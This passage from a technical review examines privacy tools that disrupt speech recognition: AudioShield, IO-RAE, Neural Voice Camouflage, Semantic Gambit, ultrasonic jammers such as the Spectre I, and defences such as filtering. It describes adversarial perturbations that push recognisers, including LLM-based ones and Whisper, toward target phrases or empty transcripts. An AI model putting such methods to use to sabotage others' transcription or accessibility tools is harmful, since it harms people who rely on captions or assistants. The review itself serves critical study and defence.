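The researchers compared four autoencoders and chose VITS, a text-to-speech model that can also encode recordings. It can handle voices absent from its training data, and its output had the highest estimated quality of the four, with a NISQA score of 3.84. Clean recordings scored 3.99 in a later test, so the autoencoder seems to reduce quality only slightly, and most of the loss in AudioShield's output probably comes from the perturbation.

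The paper also gives a mathematical argument that the sound can't change too much. It assumes that the decoder magnifies any change in the code by at most a factor a, and it caps every number in δ at τ. For two codes z₁ and z₂, it derives

P[ ‖D(z₁) − D(z₂)‖ ≤ r ] ≥ 1 − min(1, a²τ / r²)

where ‖…‖ is the largest difference between corresponding samples of the two sounds. A small τ makes a large difference unlikely. But the researchers give no value for a, so the formula yields no actual limit. It also measures changes in the waveform, which are a poor guide to what people hear. AudioShield's published waveforms look very different from the originals.

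### Training the perturbation towards a phrase

To compute δ, Jin and colleagues used DeepSpeech2 as the surrogate model and 500 audiobook clips as training data. They chose a target phrase t, such as "open the door", and looked for a perturbation that makes the surrogate write this phrase whatever the speaker says. The program minimises the average, over the training clips, of

L_ASR(f(D(E(x) + δ + p)), t) + λ · L_sim(z_t, δ), with every number in δ no larger than τ

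The first term is small when the surrogate f assigns a high probability to the target phrase. The p is random noise that the program adds to the code during training so that δ doesn't depend on details of these 500 clips.

In the second term, z_t is the code of a synthetic voice saying the phrase, and λ is the term's weight. L_sim uses cosine similarity and is meant to pull δ towards z_t. The paper says that training minimises the cosine similarity, which would push the two apart, but its stated aim requires maximising it. AdvDDoS also used the features of a real phrase to improve transfer.

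To start the search, the program synthesises the phrase in several random voices, shrinks each code step by step until the surrogate no longer recognises it, and uses the version with the smallest remaining error as the first δ. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* that training takes about 30 hours on one graphics card. The software provider has to train only once for each phrase.

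The pull towards the phrase helped much more on some services than on others. Without it, AudioShield protected 77% of clips on Google's service, 74% on Amazon's and 55% each on iFlytek's and Alibaba's. Adding it raised the iFlytek and Alibaba figures by about 25 percentage points, but Amazon's by only three.

The target phrase doesn't appear in the published examples from iFlytek's service. The service transcribed "one season, they might do well" as "most of the time".

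### Results on commercial and open recognisers

The main test used 2,000 English clips of one to five seconds. A clip counted as protected if at least half of its characters were wrong. Jin and colleagues also ran three older universal methods on the same clips: the sound by Neekhara and colleagues, AdvDDoS, and a method published by Wei Zong and colleagues in 2021 that tries to make a recogniser output a chosen phrase. These are the protection success rates with "open the door" as the target phrase, except for Neekhara and colleagues' method, which has no target:

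| Recogniser | Neekhara and colleagues | Zong and colleagues | AdvDDoS | AudioShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31.10% | 62.67% | 31.02% | 90.55% |
| Amazon | 32.27% | 50.31% | 19.19% | 77.75% |
| iFlytek | 74.60% | 50.34% | 39.85% | 80.10% |
| Alibaba | 58.17% | 51.10% | 63.76% | 81.05% |
| Qwen-Audio | 45.08% | 70.38% | 45.00% | 77.22% |
| MooER | 39.49% | 63.64% | 47.93% | 79.99% |
| Whisper | 24.42% | 66.48% | 36.21% | 85.43% |

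AudioShield averaged 80.88% across Whisper large-v3 and two models built on large language models, Qwen-Audio and MooER, almost the same as its 82.36% on the commercial services. The older methods were much less consistent, which is a serious weakness for a caller who doesn't know which system the eavesdropper is using.

AudioShield didn't always cause the most errors. On Alibaba's service, AdvDDoS caused a word error rate of 101%, compared with 88% for AudioShield, but protected fewer clips. A few transcripts with many added words can raise the average error rate while the others stay readable, so the share of protected clips is the more useful figure.

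The researchers picked "open the door" from ten candidate phrases after comparing protection and sound quality on these same services. In actual use, the program would choose at random among perturbations trained on different phrases, so the average over all ten is a better estimate of its protection. On average, AudioShield protected 85% of clips on both Google and Amazon and 71% on both iFlytek and Alibaba. With the worst phrase, it protected only 54% of clips on Alibaba.

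The choice of phrase also affects the comparison with the other methods. Zong and colleagues' method averaged 54% across the four services with "open the door" but 78% with "send a text". AudioShield averaged 89% with its best phrase, "call my wife". When each method uses its best phrase, AudioShield leads by 11 points instead of 29.

AudioShield remained effective on longer speech, protecting between 77% and 90% of 400 eight-to-ten-second clips on the four services. To cover the longer clips, it repeated the perturbation to match the length of the code. The clips are still far shorter than a telephone call, and the paper doesn't include a keyword search.

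The paper cites the commercial services as they were in July 2024, and their makers have probably changed them since. The researchers reported their findings to all four companies and suggested countermeasures.

### Clips that returned no text

The protection rates leave out every clip for which a commercial service returned no text or only "NA". Jin and colleagues treat these as failed recognitions, possibly because the service had detected a problem with the sound. They also removed open-model transcripts that were just a short string repeated many times. An eavesdropper learns nothing from either kind of output, so these clips are successes for the speaker.

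This matters most for Zong and colleagues' method. Google returned no text for an average of 1,480 of the method's 2,000 clips, so the published rates for Google cover only about a quarter of the clips. For AudioShield, Google returned no text for 469 clips.

The published counts allow a rough correction, in which clips without text count as protected. These are the averages across the four commercial services and, where a method has a target phrase, across all ten phrases:

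| Method | Clips without text discarded | Clips without text counted as protected |
|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues | 49% | 52% |
| Zong and colleagues | 57% | 73% |
| AdvDDoS | 44% | 48% |
| AudioShield | 78% | 79% |

The correction is approximate because it combines average counts with average success rates, but it reduces AudioShield's lead over Zong and colleagues' method from about 21 points to 5. The two methods are then about level on Google, at 89% for AudioShield and 90% for the older method. On MooER, the older method would lead 90% to 84%.

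The scoring rule therefore understates how well the noisiest method works, although empty transcripts could draw attention to a call. The older method also made speech sound terrible, with an average NISQA score of 1.14, barely above the minimum. AudioShield's main advantage over the older method is much better sound while protecting about as many clips, or somewhat more.

### Live speech and a Zoom call

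In the live test, a Bluetooth loudspeaker played ten clips to a laptop 50 centimetres away. The laptop ran AudioShield as the sound came in, and the researchers sent the output to the four commercial services. AudioShield protected eight clips on Google and nine on each of the others, an average of 87.5%. Zong and colleagues' method averaged 70%, AdvDDoS 27.5% and Neekhara and colleagues' method 25%.

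The researchers report no live test with unaltered speech, so the loudspeaker and the room could have caused some of the errors. They can't have caused many, because three of the services still got about 80% or more of the characters right when the sound by Neekhara and colleagues was tested under the same conditions.

AudioShield's protection varied widely in a larger set of trials. Jin and colleagues tested every combination of three locations, two receiving devices and three speakers, using ten clips for each and two recognisers. (The text of the paper doesn't make clear whether the speakers are people or loudspeakers.) Depending on the combination and the recogniser, AudioShield protected between two and ten of the ten clips. With speaker C, it protected 5 of 20 clips from Qwen-Audio in a bedroom and 15 of 20 outdoors, counting both devices. A caller couldn't tell during the call whether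 the protection was working.

The researchers then sent altered speech through Zoom and recorded it on the receiving computer. AudioShield still protected 80% of the clips, with an average character error rate of 67%. This result is encouraging because Skype's compression had weakened Mathov and colleagues' perturbation, but it is less informative about ordinary telephone lines, which the study didn't test.

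AudioShield delayed the speech by 409 milliseconds, while the older methods took only about 6 milliseconds because they just add a sound prepared in advance. Jin and colleagues consider the longer delay acceptable, but it adds to the network's own delay. If both callers used the program, someone who asked a question would wait an extra 0.8 seconds for the answer to begin. The researchers attribute the delay to running the autoencoder, and it is unclear whether the figure includes the wait for each stretch of speech to arrive. They report no test of a conversation between two people.

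AudioShield runs on the computer, so spyware there could still record the clean speech. To avoid this, *For Human Ears Only* (Shahid and Roy, 2025) proposes VoiceSecure, a separate microphone module that connects through an audio jack or Bluetooth. It continuously adjusts how it alters the speech to suit human hearing, and aims to hide both the words and the speaker's identity. Jin and colleagues concentrated on the words and report no test of voice identification. Shahid and Roy report that VoiceSecure outperformed traditional methods and kept the speech intelligible.

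### Sound quality and understanding

To measure sound quality, Jin and colleagues recruited listeners through Mechanical Turk and used ratings from 49 of them. Each heard 25 short clips, five of them clean and five from each method, and rated them from 1 to 5. These are the averages, together with the NISQA estimates and the results of the live test:

| Speech | NISQA, prepared clips | Listeners, prepared clips | NISQA, live | Listeners, live |
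|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.37 | 1.95 |
| Zong and colleagues | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| AdvDDoS | 1.54 | 1.44 | 1.07 | 1.80 |
| AudioShield | 2.45 | 2.91 | 3.54 | 3.12 |
| Clean speech | 3.99 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

On the rating scale, 2 meant noticeable noise and poor naturalness, and 3 meant slight noise and average naturalness. AudioShield's 2.91 is a clear improvement on the older methods, but the paper doesn't give the same listeners' ratings of the clean clips, so the machine estimate is the only measure of how much quality was lost relative to ordinary speech. In the Zoom trial, 36 listeners gave the received speech an average of 3.61.

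NISQA scored the live output more than a point higher than the prepared clips, which is odd because the live sound had also passed through a loudspeaker and a microphone. The researchers don't explain the difference. With only ten live clips, the selection may have had a large effect on the score.

Tightening the limit on the perturbation δ improved sound quality but protected fewer clips against Google. When the researchers loosened the limit by a fifth, the NISQA quality score fell from 2.45 to 1.72.

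None of these scores measures whether people understood the words. The questionnaire asked participants to type what they heard, but the paper reports no results from that question. This is the most important missing figure for a caller. A decoder trained to produce natural speech could replace one speech sound with another that sounds just as natural. The Kenansville study, by contrast, checked its listeners' transcripts against the original. Given its ratings, AudioShield probably leaves much of the speech understandable, but no one has published an estimate of how many words listeners miss.

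### Altered speech played to voice assistants

Jin and colleagues also played altered recordings from a laptop to Google Assistant and Alexa on one phone and Siri on another. They had trained AudioShield for this by simulating the echoes of real rooms, using 615 acoustic measurements. The table gives the number of clips out of ten that counted as protected at 10, 20 and 50 centimetres:

| Method | Google Assistant | Alexa | Siri |
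|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues | 3, 5, 5 | 4, 3, 0 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Zong and colleagues | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 3 |
| AdvDDoS | 7, 6, 5 | 4, 5, 2 | 6, 4, 2 |
| AudioShield | 10, 7, 5 | 4, 5, 3 | 10, 10, 8 |

AudioShield's average was 69%. On Siri it clearly did best, but on Alexa it tied with AdvDDoS at the two shorter distances and was only one clip ahead at 50 centimetres.

The researchers played each clip three times and kept the best result. AudioShield succeeded on five of ten clips with Google Assistant at 50 centimetres. Its success rate on a single play could therefore be anywhere from about 21%, if the plays were independent, to 50%, if each clip gave the same result every time. The small sample adds further uncertainty.

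This test counted an assistant's silence as a failure, whereas the test on transcription services excluded clips that produced no text. Alexa produced no output for any clip altered with Zong and colleagues' method, so its row contains three zeros. The researchers blame the noise, and they are right that such a recording is unpleasant to listen to, but an assistant that outputs nothing hasn't revealed what the speaker said.

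If the person at the other end plays a call through a loudspeaker, the caller's altered speech could reach a voice assistant and might disrupt a bystander's dictation software or an accessibility tool. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend using headphones in public places.

### Disguises that the receiver can remove

With AudioShield, the person at the other end must listen to the altered speech. *IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a perturbation that an authorised receiver can remove. The method hides the instructions for removing it in the altered recording. It works on finished recordings and conceals only selected keywords, but it hides them from people as well as machines.

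The program transcribes the recording and picks out the most important words. A large language model suggests plausible replacements, and the program keeps the ones that are easiest to make the surrogate, a version of DeepSpeech, output. Another tool finds where each keyword begins and ends. The program then lowers the keyword's volume by up to a factor of 30 and spends up to 200 rounds computing a perturbation that makes the surrogate transcribe it as the replacement.

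Ordinary perturbations often sound harsh because they contain a lot of high-frequency energy. Zhu and colleagues therefore add up the perturbation's samples as they go, so that each new sample is the sum of all the earlier ones plus itself. If Δ(k) is the strength of the original perturbation at frequency number k, and N is the number of samples, the sum has approximately the strength

C(k) ≈ Δ(k) / (1 − e^(−2πi·k/N))

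The denominator is close to zero at low frequencies, so the result is large. At 16,000 samples per second, the division multiplies a component at 100 hertz by about 25 and halves one at 8,000 hertz. A later paper, *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026), builds on this method for medical recordings, which need to keep the rhythm and melody of a patient's speech for diagnosis while hiding the words.

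To make the change reversible, the program stores a compressed description of the perturbation in the least significant bits (the last binary digits) of the recording's samples, where changes are almost inaudible. The description is about three kilobytes per clip. The program also stores the position of each change and how much it lowered the volume. The receiver's program uses this information to rebuild the perturbation, subtract it and restore the volume.

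On three collections of speech, the surrogate transcribed the keywords as the chosen replacements in 95% to 96.5% of altered clips. Other open recognisers failed to recognise the original keywords in 85.5% to 100% of clips. In a separate test, Google's service failed on all 50 altered clips but transcribed them correctly again after recovery. The recovered sound scored between 4.28 and 4.45 on PESQ, an older automated estimate of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5. The remaining error was less than 1% of the speech's amplitude, so the recovery is very good but not exact.

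Much of the success against unfamiliar recognisers may come from turning the keywords down, because a recogniser can hardly transcribe an almost inaudible word, with or without the perturbation. The paper doesn't compare the method with silencing the keywords, which would test what the perturbation adds. It also reports no listening test, although one of its main claims is that the method hides the words from people.

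The audio formats MP3 and Opus discard detail to save space, which would almost certainly destroy the information this method stores in the last digits of the samples. Zhu and colleagues found that the keywords stayed hidden after such compression, but they report no attempt to recover the original. On a compressed call, the receiver could therefore be missing the same words as the eavesdropper.

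The paper also doesn't describe a secret key. An eavesdropper who knows the method and its format could therefore read the hidden information and undo the change, just as an authorised receiver would. Encrypting the hidden information would fix this, but the sender and receiver would then need to share a key, which they could use to encrypt the whole recording instead.

For a live call, end-to-end encryption is better in almost every respect:

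| | AudioShield | IO-RAE | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a tap on the line yields | Altered speech that a person may understand | Speech with the keywords hidden | Unreadable data |
| What the receiver needs | Nothing extra | The recovery program and an uncompressed recording | A compatible app and a key |
| What the receiver hears | Altered speech | Nearly the original | Normal speech |
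| Suitable for live calls | Yes, with a delay | No | Yes |

Reversible protection makes more sense for stored recordings. A company could hide the names in its archived calls, let staff play the calls on ordinary equipment, and restore the names if a court asked for them. If the calls were encrypted instead, staff could not play them without the key.

AudioShield can still add protection to an encrypted call. Encryption ends at the receiver's device, where a note-taking app or spyware can feed the decrypted speech to a recogniser. The changes AudioShield makes before sending remain in the speech after decryption, whereas a recording restored by IO-RAE is as easy to transcribe as the original.

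## Playing sound into a room to spoil recordings

AudioShield can alter speech because the speech passes through the caller's computer before being sent. In a face-to-face conversation, the speaker's words directly reach every microphone in the room, including a colleague's wearable recorder, so the speaker can only add more sound. Some researchers have tried adding a quiet perturbation that confuses the speech recogniser, while ultrasonic jammers spoil the recording itself.

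### The timing problem

A perturbation tailored to a word has to reach the microphone together with that word. By the time a program has recorded the word, computed the perturbation and played it, the speaker has moved on, and a late perturbation doesn't help much. At 48,000 samples per second, a program that tried to respond to each sample before the next one arrived would have about 20 microseconds. A universal perturbation avoids the delay because it doesn't depend on what the speaker says, but Mathov and colleagues found that an eavesdropper can remove most of the effect of a fixed sound with ordinary noise cancellation.

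In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) trained a neural network to produce, in advance, a single sound that should cause errors whatever the speaker says next. The network doesn't predict the speech itself, because speech could continue in too many ways.

Let x_t be the speech up to time t, y_t its correct transcript and f the recogniser. Training looks for the network g that maximises

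E[ L(f(x_t + g(x_{t−r−δ})), y_t) ], with every sample of the perturbation smaller than ε

L is the recogniser's training loss and E is the average over many recordings. The perturbation lasts r seconds, and δ is the time allowed for recording the speech, then computing and playing the perturbation. In the experiments, both were half a second, and the network used the most recent two seconds of recorded speech. For example, to cover 10.0 to 10.5 seconds, it used the sound from 7.5 to 9.5 seconds. The first 2.5 seconds of each recording were therefore unprotected.

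Computing a perturbation took only 14 milliseconds, so most of the half second was set aside for recording and playback. Allowing 0.75 or 1 second instead gave worse results because the network had to predict further ahead.

### How well Neural Voice Camouflage worked

Chiquier and colleagues trained the network against DeepSpeech and tested it on audiobooks. They also gave the altered recordings to Wav2Vec 2.0, a newer recogniser that had played no part in the training. The table shows the word error rates, with the loudness of each added sound as a share of the speech's peak amplitude:

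| Added sound | Loudness | DeepSpeech | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| White noise | 0.8% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| White noise | 5% | 28.4% | 22.0% |
| White noise | 10% | 47.1% | 70.3% |
| Standard perturbation, played late | 0.8% | 20.5% | 44.4% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage | 0.8% | 80.2% | 28.0% |
| Standard perturbation, whole recording known in advance | 0.8% | 100.9% | 94.5% |

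The main claim, that the method is 3.9 times as effective as earlier ones, comes from comparing its 80.2% with the 20.5% for a perturbation played too late. Against DeepSpeech, the method clearly outperformed anything else that could run live, even white noise more than ten times as loud.

The attack was much weaker on Wav2Vec 2.0, where the character error rate was only 6.4%. With English words of average length, that is little more than one wrong character in each wrong word, compared with about three or four on DeepSpeech. A reader could probably still follow the Wav2Vec 2.0 transcript, and a search that tolerates misspellings would find most keywords. White noise at 10% of the speech's peak did far more damage on Wav2Vec 2.0 than the attack did, although people would also notice it more.

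To test whether the network adapts to the speaker, the researchers swapped perturbations between recordings. DeepSpeech's error rate fell from 80% to 35%, so roughly two-thirds of the errors added by the perturbations depended on the match between perturbation and speech. The rest came from features of the sound that disrupt any speech.

Long words were easier to disrupt than short ones. DeepSpeech hardly ever recognised "remembered", but it still got "held" and "often" right. The most common words, such as "the" and "they", were the hardest to hide. Chiquier and colleagues point out that these words reveal little, but many names and sensitive terms are also short.

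An eavesdropper can also prepare for the attack by removing noise from recordings or by training the speech recogniser on altered ones. When the researchers retrained their network against each defence, DeepSpeech's error rate was 47% with noise removal and 53% with training on altered recordings. Someone using the attack in a real room wouldn't know which defence to train against.

Chiquier and colleagues compare the sound of the perturbation to a quiet air conditioner. People who transcribed the recordings made only 4% more errors when it was present. This measures what people understood, which a sound-quality score does not.

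The error rates were measured by adding the perturbation to audio files. For the room tests, a person spoke in two places while loudspeakers played the perturbation and another device recorded the mixture. The researchers show a few garbled transcripts from these recordings but no error rates, so it isn't clear how often the method works in a room.

Some loss seems likely. The researchers did not simulate room echoes during training, reasoning that strong echoes already defeat recognisers, but Li and colleagues found that their guitar music stopped working on a real Amazon Echo when they left out simulated rooms. The network was also trained on clean speech, whereas a microphone in the room would pick up the perturbation that the loudspeaker had just played. The program could try to subtract what it played, but echoes would make this imperfect.

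*VSMask* (2023) later used similar forecasting to protect live speech from voice cloning. For transcription, the next step was to give the network some information about what the speaker was about to say.

### Predicting the next words

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes Semantic Gambit, a method that uses a language model to help generate the perturbation. A speech recogniser transcribes the first one to four seconds of a recording, and Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens. A second network combines the text with the sound to produce a three-second perturbation. Its energy is 20 decibels below that of the speech, so it has about a tenth of the amplitude.

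On a data-centre graphics card, the whole process took an average of 0.66 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the language model. That is fast enough to keep up with speech, since each perturbation lasts three seconds. But the best result assumes that the perturbation starts the instant the program stops listening. These are the word error rates on Wav2Vec 2.0, which got about 2% of words wrong without an attack:

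| Speech heard first | No delay, sound and text | No delay, sound only | 1 s delay, sound and text | 1 s delay, sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 35.6% | 15.2% | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| 2 s | 32.7% | 12.6% | 19.0% | 13.4% |
| 3 s | 22.7% | 14.8% | 11.3% | 11.1% |
| 4 s | 20.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 17.7% |

The paper's headline result, in the first row, is that the text raised the error rate by 20 percentage points, to 35.6%. But a program that needs 0.66 seconds can't achieve this in a live conversation. One second is the only delay Xie and colleagues tested that is long enough, and at that delay the text added between 0.2 and 5.5 points.

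It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from predicting words. The sound-only version lacks both the prediction and the transcript of earlier speech, so the comparison measures their combined value. In another test, the researchers replaced the prediction with a transcript of the words that were actually coming. If the method worked because its predictions were accurate, this should have raised the error rate, but with no delay and one second of speech the rate was only 23.5%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the prediction doesn't have to match what the speaker says.

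A simpler explanation is that the figures vary a lot from one training run to the next. With one second of speech and a half-second delay, the sound-only version did better than the one with text, and three alternative network designs changed the ranking again. The published confidence intervals cover differences between recordings but not between training runs, so the 35.6% may be partly luck.

Surprisingly, Semantic Gambit beat a standard attack that had access to the whole recording and its correct transcript. An ideal attack with that much information would do at least as well as Semantic Gambit, since the same perturbation was available to it. The standard attack must therefore have stopped well short of the best solution, so its results are a poor guide to what a perturbation of this size can do.

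The attack covers only three seconds of each recording, which keeps the overall error rate down. When the program received one second of speech before the attack and there was no delay, the median error rate was 93% for sentences of 6 to 15 words and 27% for longer ones. Covering a whole conversation would require repeating the process while the loudspeaker's own sound interferes with what the program picks up, which the experiments didn't test.

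Xie and colleagues also rebuilt the network from Neural Voice Camouflage and trained it against Wav2Vec 2.0. It caused error rates of only 2% to 12% in that recogniser. Chiquier and colleagues had reported 28% on a version of the same recogniser, even though they had not trained their network against it. Part of the difference must come from Xie and colleagues' use of a shorter attack, since the original perturbation continued to the end of the recording. Even so, the new result gives little reason to expect the older method to work well on recognisers of this kind.

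Semantic Gambit transferred to HuBERT, a close relative of Wav2Vec 2.0, with error rates of 9% to 19% and no delay. It had almost no effect on Whisper's small model, where the error rate stayed within about 1.5 points of the 4% for unaltered speech. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder uses the surrounding words to repair a damaged passage.

The method caused many more transcription errors in short recordings that volunteers had made on their own equipment. With no delay, it typically raised the error rate by more than 150 percentage points, though Wav2Vec 2.0 already got about a quarter of the words in these recordings wrong without it. These recordings are probably closer to ordinary speech in a room than audiobooks are. But the researchers mixed all the sounds digitally, leaving playback through a loudspeaker to future work, and they tested no human listeners.

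### Ultrasonic jammers

An ultrasonic jammer doesn't need to predict anything because it doesn't depend on the words or on the recogniser. It plays sound above 20,000 hertz, which people can't hear but which produces audible noise inside a microphone. A perfect microphone would output a signal proportional to the incoming sound. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer*, describe a real one as

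S_out = A₁·S_in + A₂·S_in² + A₃·S_in³ + …

where S_in is the incoming sound, S_out the electrical signal, and A₁, A₂ and so on are constants of the microphone. The squared term does most of the work. If the ultrasound contains tones at 30,000 and 30,400 hertz, squaring their sum produces a new tone at the difference, 400 hertz, which is in the range of speech. The microphone has a filter that removes ultrasound, but the filter comes after the amplifier, when the new tone is already there. A jammer that plays many ultrasonic frequencies creates many such differences, which together cover the voice with noise.

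The recording then contains noise that affects human listeners as well as software, whereas Neural Voice Camouflage leaves the recorded speech understandable to people. Jamming is therefore the stronger protection against an eavesdropper who keeps the audio for years. People in the room still hear each other normally because their ears don't have the microphone's amplifier.

Ultrasonic jamming has limited range. In open air, doubling the distance roughly halves the amplitude of the ultrasound, which cuts the squared term to a quarter. The jamming noise therefore fades faster than the voice it is meant to cover.

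Jammers can also fail when they aren't pointed at the recording device. Chen and colleagues tested the i4, a commercial jammer that cost $750, on phones one metre away. When the jammer pointed straight at a phone, speech recognisers got almost every word wrong. At angles of more than 50 degrees, the error rate dropped to between 30% and 40%, barely above the 30% measured with no jamming. The test was strict because the researchers ran each recording through five recognisers and used the best transcript.

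Jammers with several ultrasonic loudspeakers also have blind spots, where waves from different loudspeakers cancel each other. Turning a jammer by two degrees could change its strength by 5 to 10 decibels. *Wearable Microphone Jamming*, the peer-reviewed study by Chen, Li and colleagues that followed in 2020, reports that blind spots make up 17% of locations within 1.2 metres of a typical jammer. Someone speaking can't hear the ultrasound, so they can't tell whether a hidden microphone is in a blind spot.

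The researchers' answer was a bracelet with 23 small ultrasonic loudspeakers arranged in a ring. It sends sound in many directions, and as the wearer gestures, the blind spots move. A microphone in a blind spot may catch a word or two before the next movement exposes it to the noise. The peer-reviewed study compared average word error rates over a range of angles:

| Jammer | Average word error rate | Standard deviation |
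|---|---|---|
| Bracelet | 96.6% | 4.0 points |
| i4 | 57.6% | 35.0 points |
| Flat panel of nine loudspeakers | 38.9% | 21.7 points |

The bracelet's small standard deviation matters as much as its high average, because a person speaking usually doesn't know where the microphone is. When the researchers hid microphones under cloth or paper, the error rate stayed above 97%. In the 2019 tests of an earlier prototype, thick covers such as a plastic case weakened the jamming considerably, but they also muffled the speech.

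Tests of the earlier prototype were closer to everyday use. Six people wore it while sitting, moving about or working in pairs, and four phones recorded from 0.8 to 1 metre away. A loudspeaker played the speech so that every test used the same voice. Error rates ranged from about 70% to 100%. When two people in the room each wore a bracelet, the rates exceeded 90% on all four phones.

Chen and colleagues argue that a 75% error rate is enough because the remaining words are of little use, but their own examples cast doubt on this. In one, a sentence about a "confused complaint" against a wizard became "Get confused complete to get to the wizards", which a search for "wizards" would still find.

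Results also depend on the microphone. In the first tests, a Xiaomi phone was easier to jam than two iPhones, whose error rates rose and fell sharply with small changes in angle. Chen and colleagues saw no improvement in phones released over the previous five years and doubted that manufacturers would pay for better microphones. Chiquier and colleagues object that a designer could build a microphone that filters out the ultrasound.

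These measurements are more than six years old. Recognisers have become better at handling noise, so they might recover more words from the same recordings today. Hobbyists still build such jammers. *Mic Jammer Relies On Ultrasound* (Skyforest, 2026) describes one intended to overcome the noise filtering in current phones, but showing that it works would require error rates measured on those phones.

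### Spectre I

In March 2026 a startup called Deveillance announced the Spectre I, a $1,199 jammer that it aimed to ship in August 2026. Android Authority describes it as about the size of a small Bluetooth speaker and quotes the company's promise that an inaudible signal will stop every microphone within range from recording intelligible speech. T3's *This gadget actively stops AI from recording your conversations* reports a claimed range of two metres.

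If Spectre I uses ultrasound, a two-metre range would be hard to achieve. The jamming noise would be about a quarter as strong at two metres as at one, and the i4 failed from most angles at one metre. A more powerful device with a better layout might manage it. The promise to stop every microphone is harder to believe, given how much phones differed in the Chicago tests.

The company also says that the device detects nearby microphones and uses AI to generate signals that disrupt them. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, wrote on X that this claim would require extraordinary proof. He suspects that the device only scans for Wi-Fi and similar signals, which would miss a recorder with no radio or a phone in aeroplane mode. The Daily Dot's *This startup says its $1,199 gadget can block listening devices* reports his criticism, as well as a coupon that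 reduced the price to $839.99 and do-it-yourself jammer kits that cost as little as $50.

To confirm the range, an independent tester would have to measure error rates on several phones at different distances and angles. The Chicago researchers varied only the angle when they tested the i4. A demonstration with one phone directly in front of the device would prove little, because the i4 could pass that test too.

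### Bystanders and the law

A jammer can't target only an eavesdropper's microphone. Chen and colleagues warn that their bracelet could disable hearing aids and personal emergency alarms, as well as the wearer's own phone. They think people would easily notice the problem and switch the jammer off, since its range is short. But the person whose hearing aid fails may not know why, and the bracelet's wearer may not know that anyone nearby uses one. With an emergency alarm, the problem might go unnoticed until its owner needs help.

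A perturbation aimed at speech recognisers affects different people. It leaves a phone call or hearing aid usable but could garble the live captions that a deaf colleague relies on. Xie and colleagues raise a related concern about people who depend on spoken communication and have few ways to check a recogniser's transcript.

The best-known laws against jamming concern radio. In the United States, section 333 of the Communications Act forbids deliberate interference with authorised radio communications, which the Act defines as transmissions by radio. The UK's Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 similarly covers signals carried by electromagnetic energy. Ultrasound is a vibration of the air, so on a plain reading neither ban applies to a device that emits only sound. A jammer that also disrupted Wi-Fi or Bluetooth could fall under these bans, and someone who disables another person's medical device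 could face liability under other laws.

The law also restricts the person who makes the recording. US federal wiretap law generally allows people to record a conversation if they take part in it or one participant has agreed, unless they intend to commit a crime or another wrongful act. Section 632 of California's Penal Code requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Someone who secretly records a private meeting with a wearable note-taker may therefore be committing a crime in California without breaking federal law.

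Where everyone in a conversation must agree to be recorded, a person can refuse and ask for the recorder to be switched off. This protects the conversation without disabling anyone's hearing aid, but it works only if the person knows about the recorder and its owner complies.

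## How recognisers can be hardened, and how long protection lasts

Anyone who runs a recogniser can clean the sound before transcription, look for signs of tampering, or train the recogniser on altered speech. The methods are largely the same whether an assistant's maker wants to keep the product working or an eavesdropper wants to transcribe calls that a speaker has tried to hide.

### Cleaning the sound before transcription

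Many perturbations consist of faint, rapid changes from one sample to the next, which a simple filter can blur. Local smoothing replaces each sample with the average of itself and its neighbours:

x̄_i = (x_{i−h} + … + x_i + … + x_{i+h}) / (2h + 1)

With h = 3, the average covers seven samples, which is less than half a millisecond of sound at 16,000 samples per second. Downsampling lowers the sampling rate and then raises it again, which removes frequencies above half the lower rate. Lowering the rate to 10,000 samples per second removes all frequencies above 5,000 hertz.

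Jin and colleagues applied three strengths of each filter to speech that AudioShield had altered. These are the protection success rates, with "open the door" as the target phrase:

| Service | No cleaning | Smoothing | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 90.6% | 89.9–91.0% | 88.6–89.5% |
| Amazon | 77.8% | 89.0–91.2% | 89.9–91.2% |
| iFlytek | 80.1% | 74.5–74.9% | 75.4–81.7% |
| Alibaba | 81.1% | 80.4–81.8% | 77.4–86.1% |

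The filters lowered protection by at most about six percentage points, on iFlytek. On Amazon's service they raised it by at least 11 points, so an eavesdropper would have done better without them. The filters probably damaged the speech. AudioShield also gives them little to remove, because it distorts the speech instead of adding faint noise. The tests kept frequencies up to 5,000 hertz, but a traditional telephone line cuts off at about 3,400, so they don't show how well AudioShield works on such a line.

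A low-pass filter, which weakens frequencies above a chosen cut-off, did better against the prefix that makes Whisper return an empty transcript. Wong and Shen tested several cut-offs on the smallest English-only model:

| Cut-off frequency | Empty transcripts with the prefix | Word error rate with the prefix | Word error rate without the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 57% |
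| 5,000 Hz | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| 6,000 Hz | 56% | 79% | 57% |
| 6,500 Hz | 37% | 72% | 57% |
| 7,000 Hz | 35% | 80% | 56% |
| 7,500 Hz | 99.5% | 99.7% | 56% |

The filter did almost no harm to ordinary speech, so using it as a precaution has little downside, but more than a third of the transcripts still came out empty at the best setting. Wong and Shen suspect that the prefix relies on frequencies between 6,500 and 7,000 hertz, but a filter at 5,000 hertz, which weakens those frequencies more, worked less well. Most of their results come from single runs, so the best cut-off could easily change in a repeat. An attacker who expected a filter could also include it in the search for the prefix, much as Li and colleagues included simulated rooms in theirs. Wong and Shen did not test the filter against such an attacker, or against the version of the attack that only tries to cut a transcript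 short.

They also tried mu-law compression, a method from telephony that stores each sample x as

sign(x) · ln(1 + 255·|x|) / ln(256)

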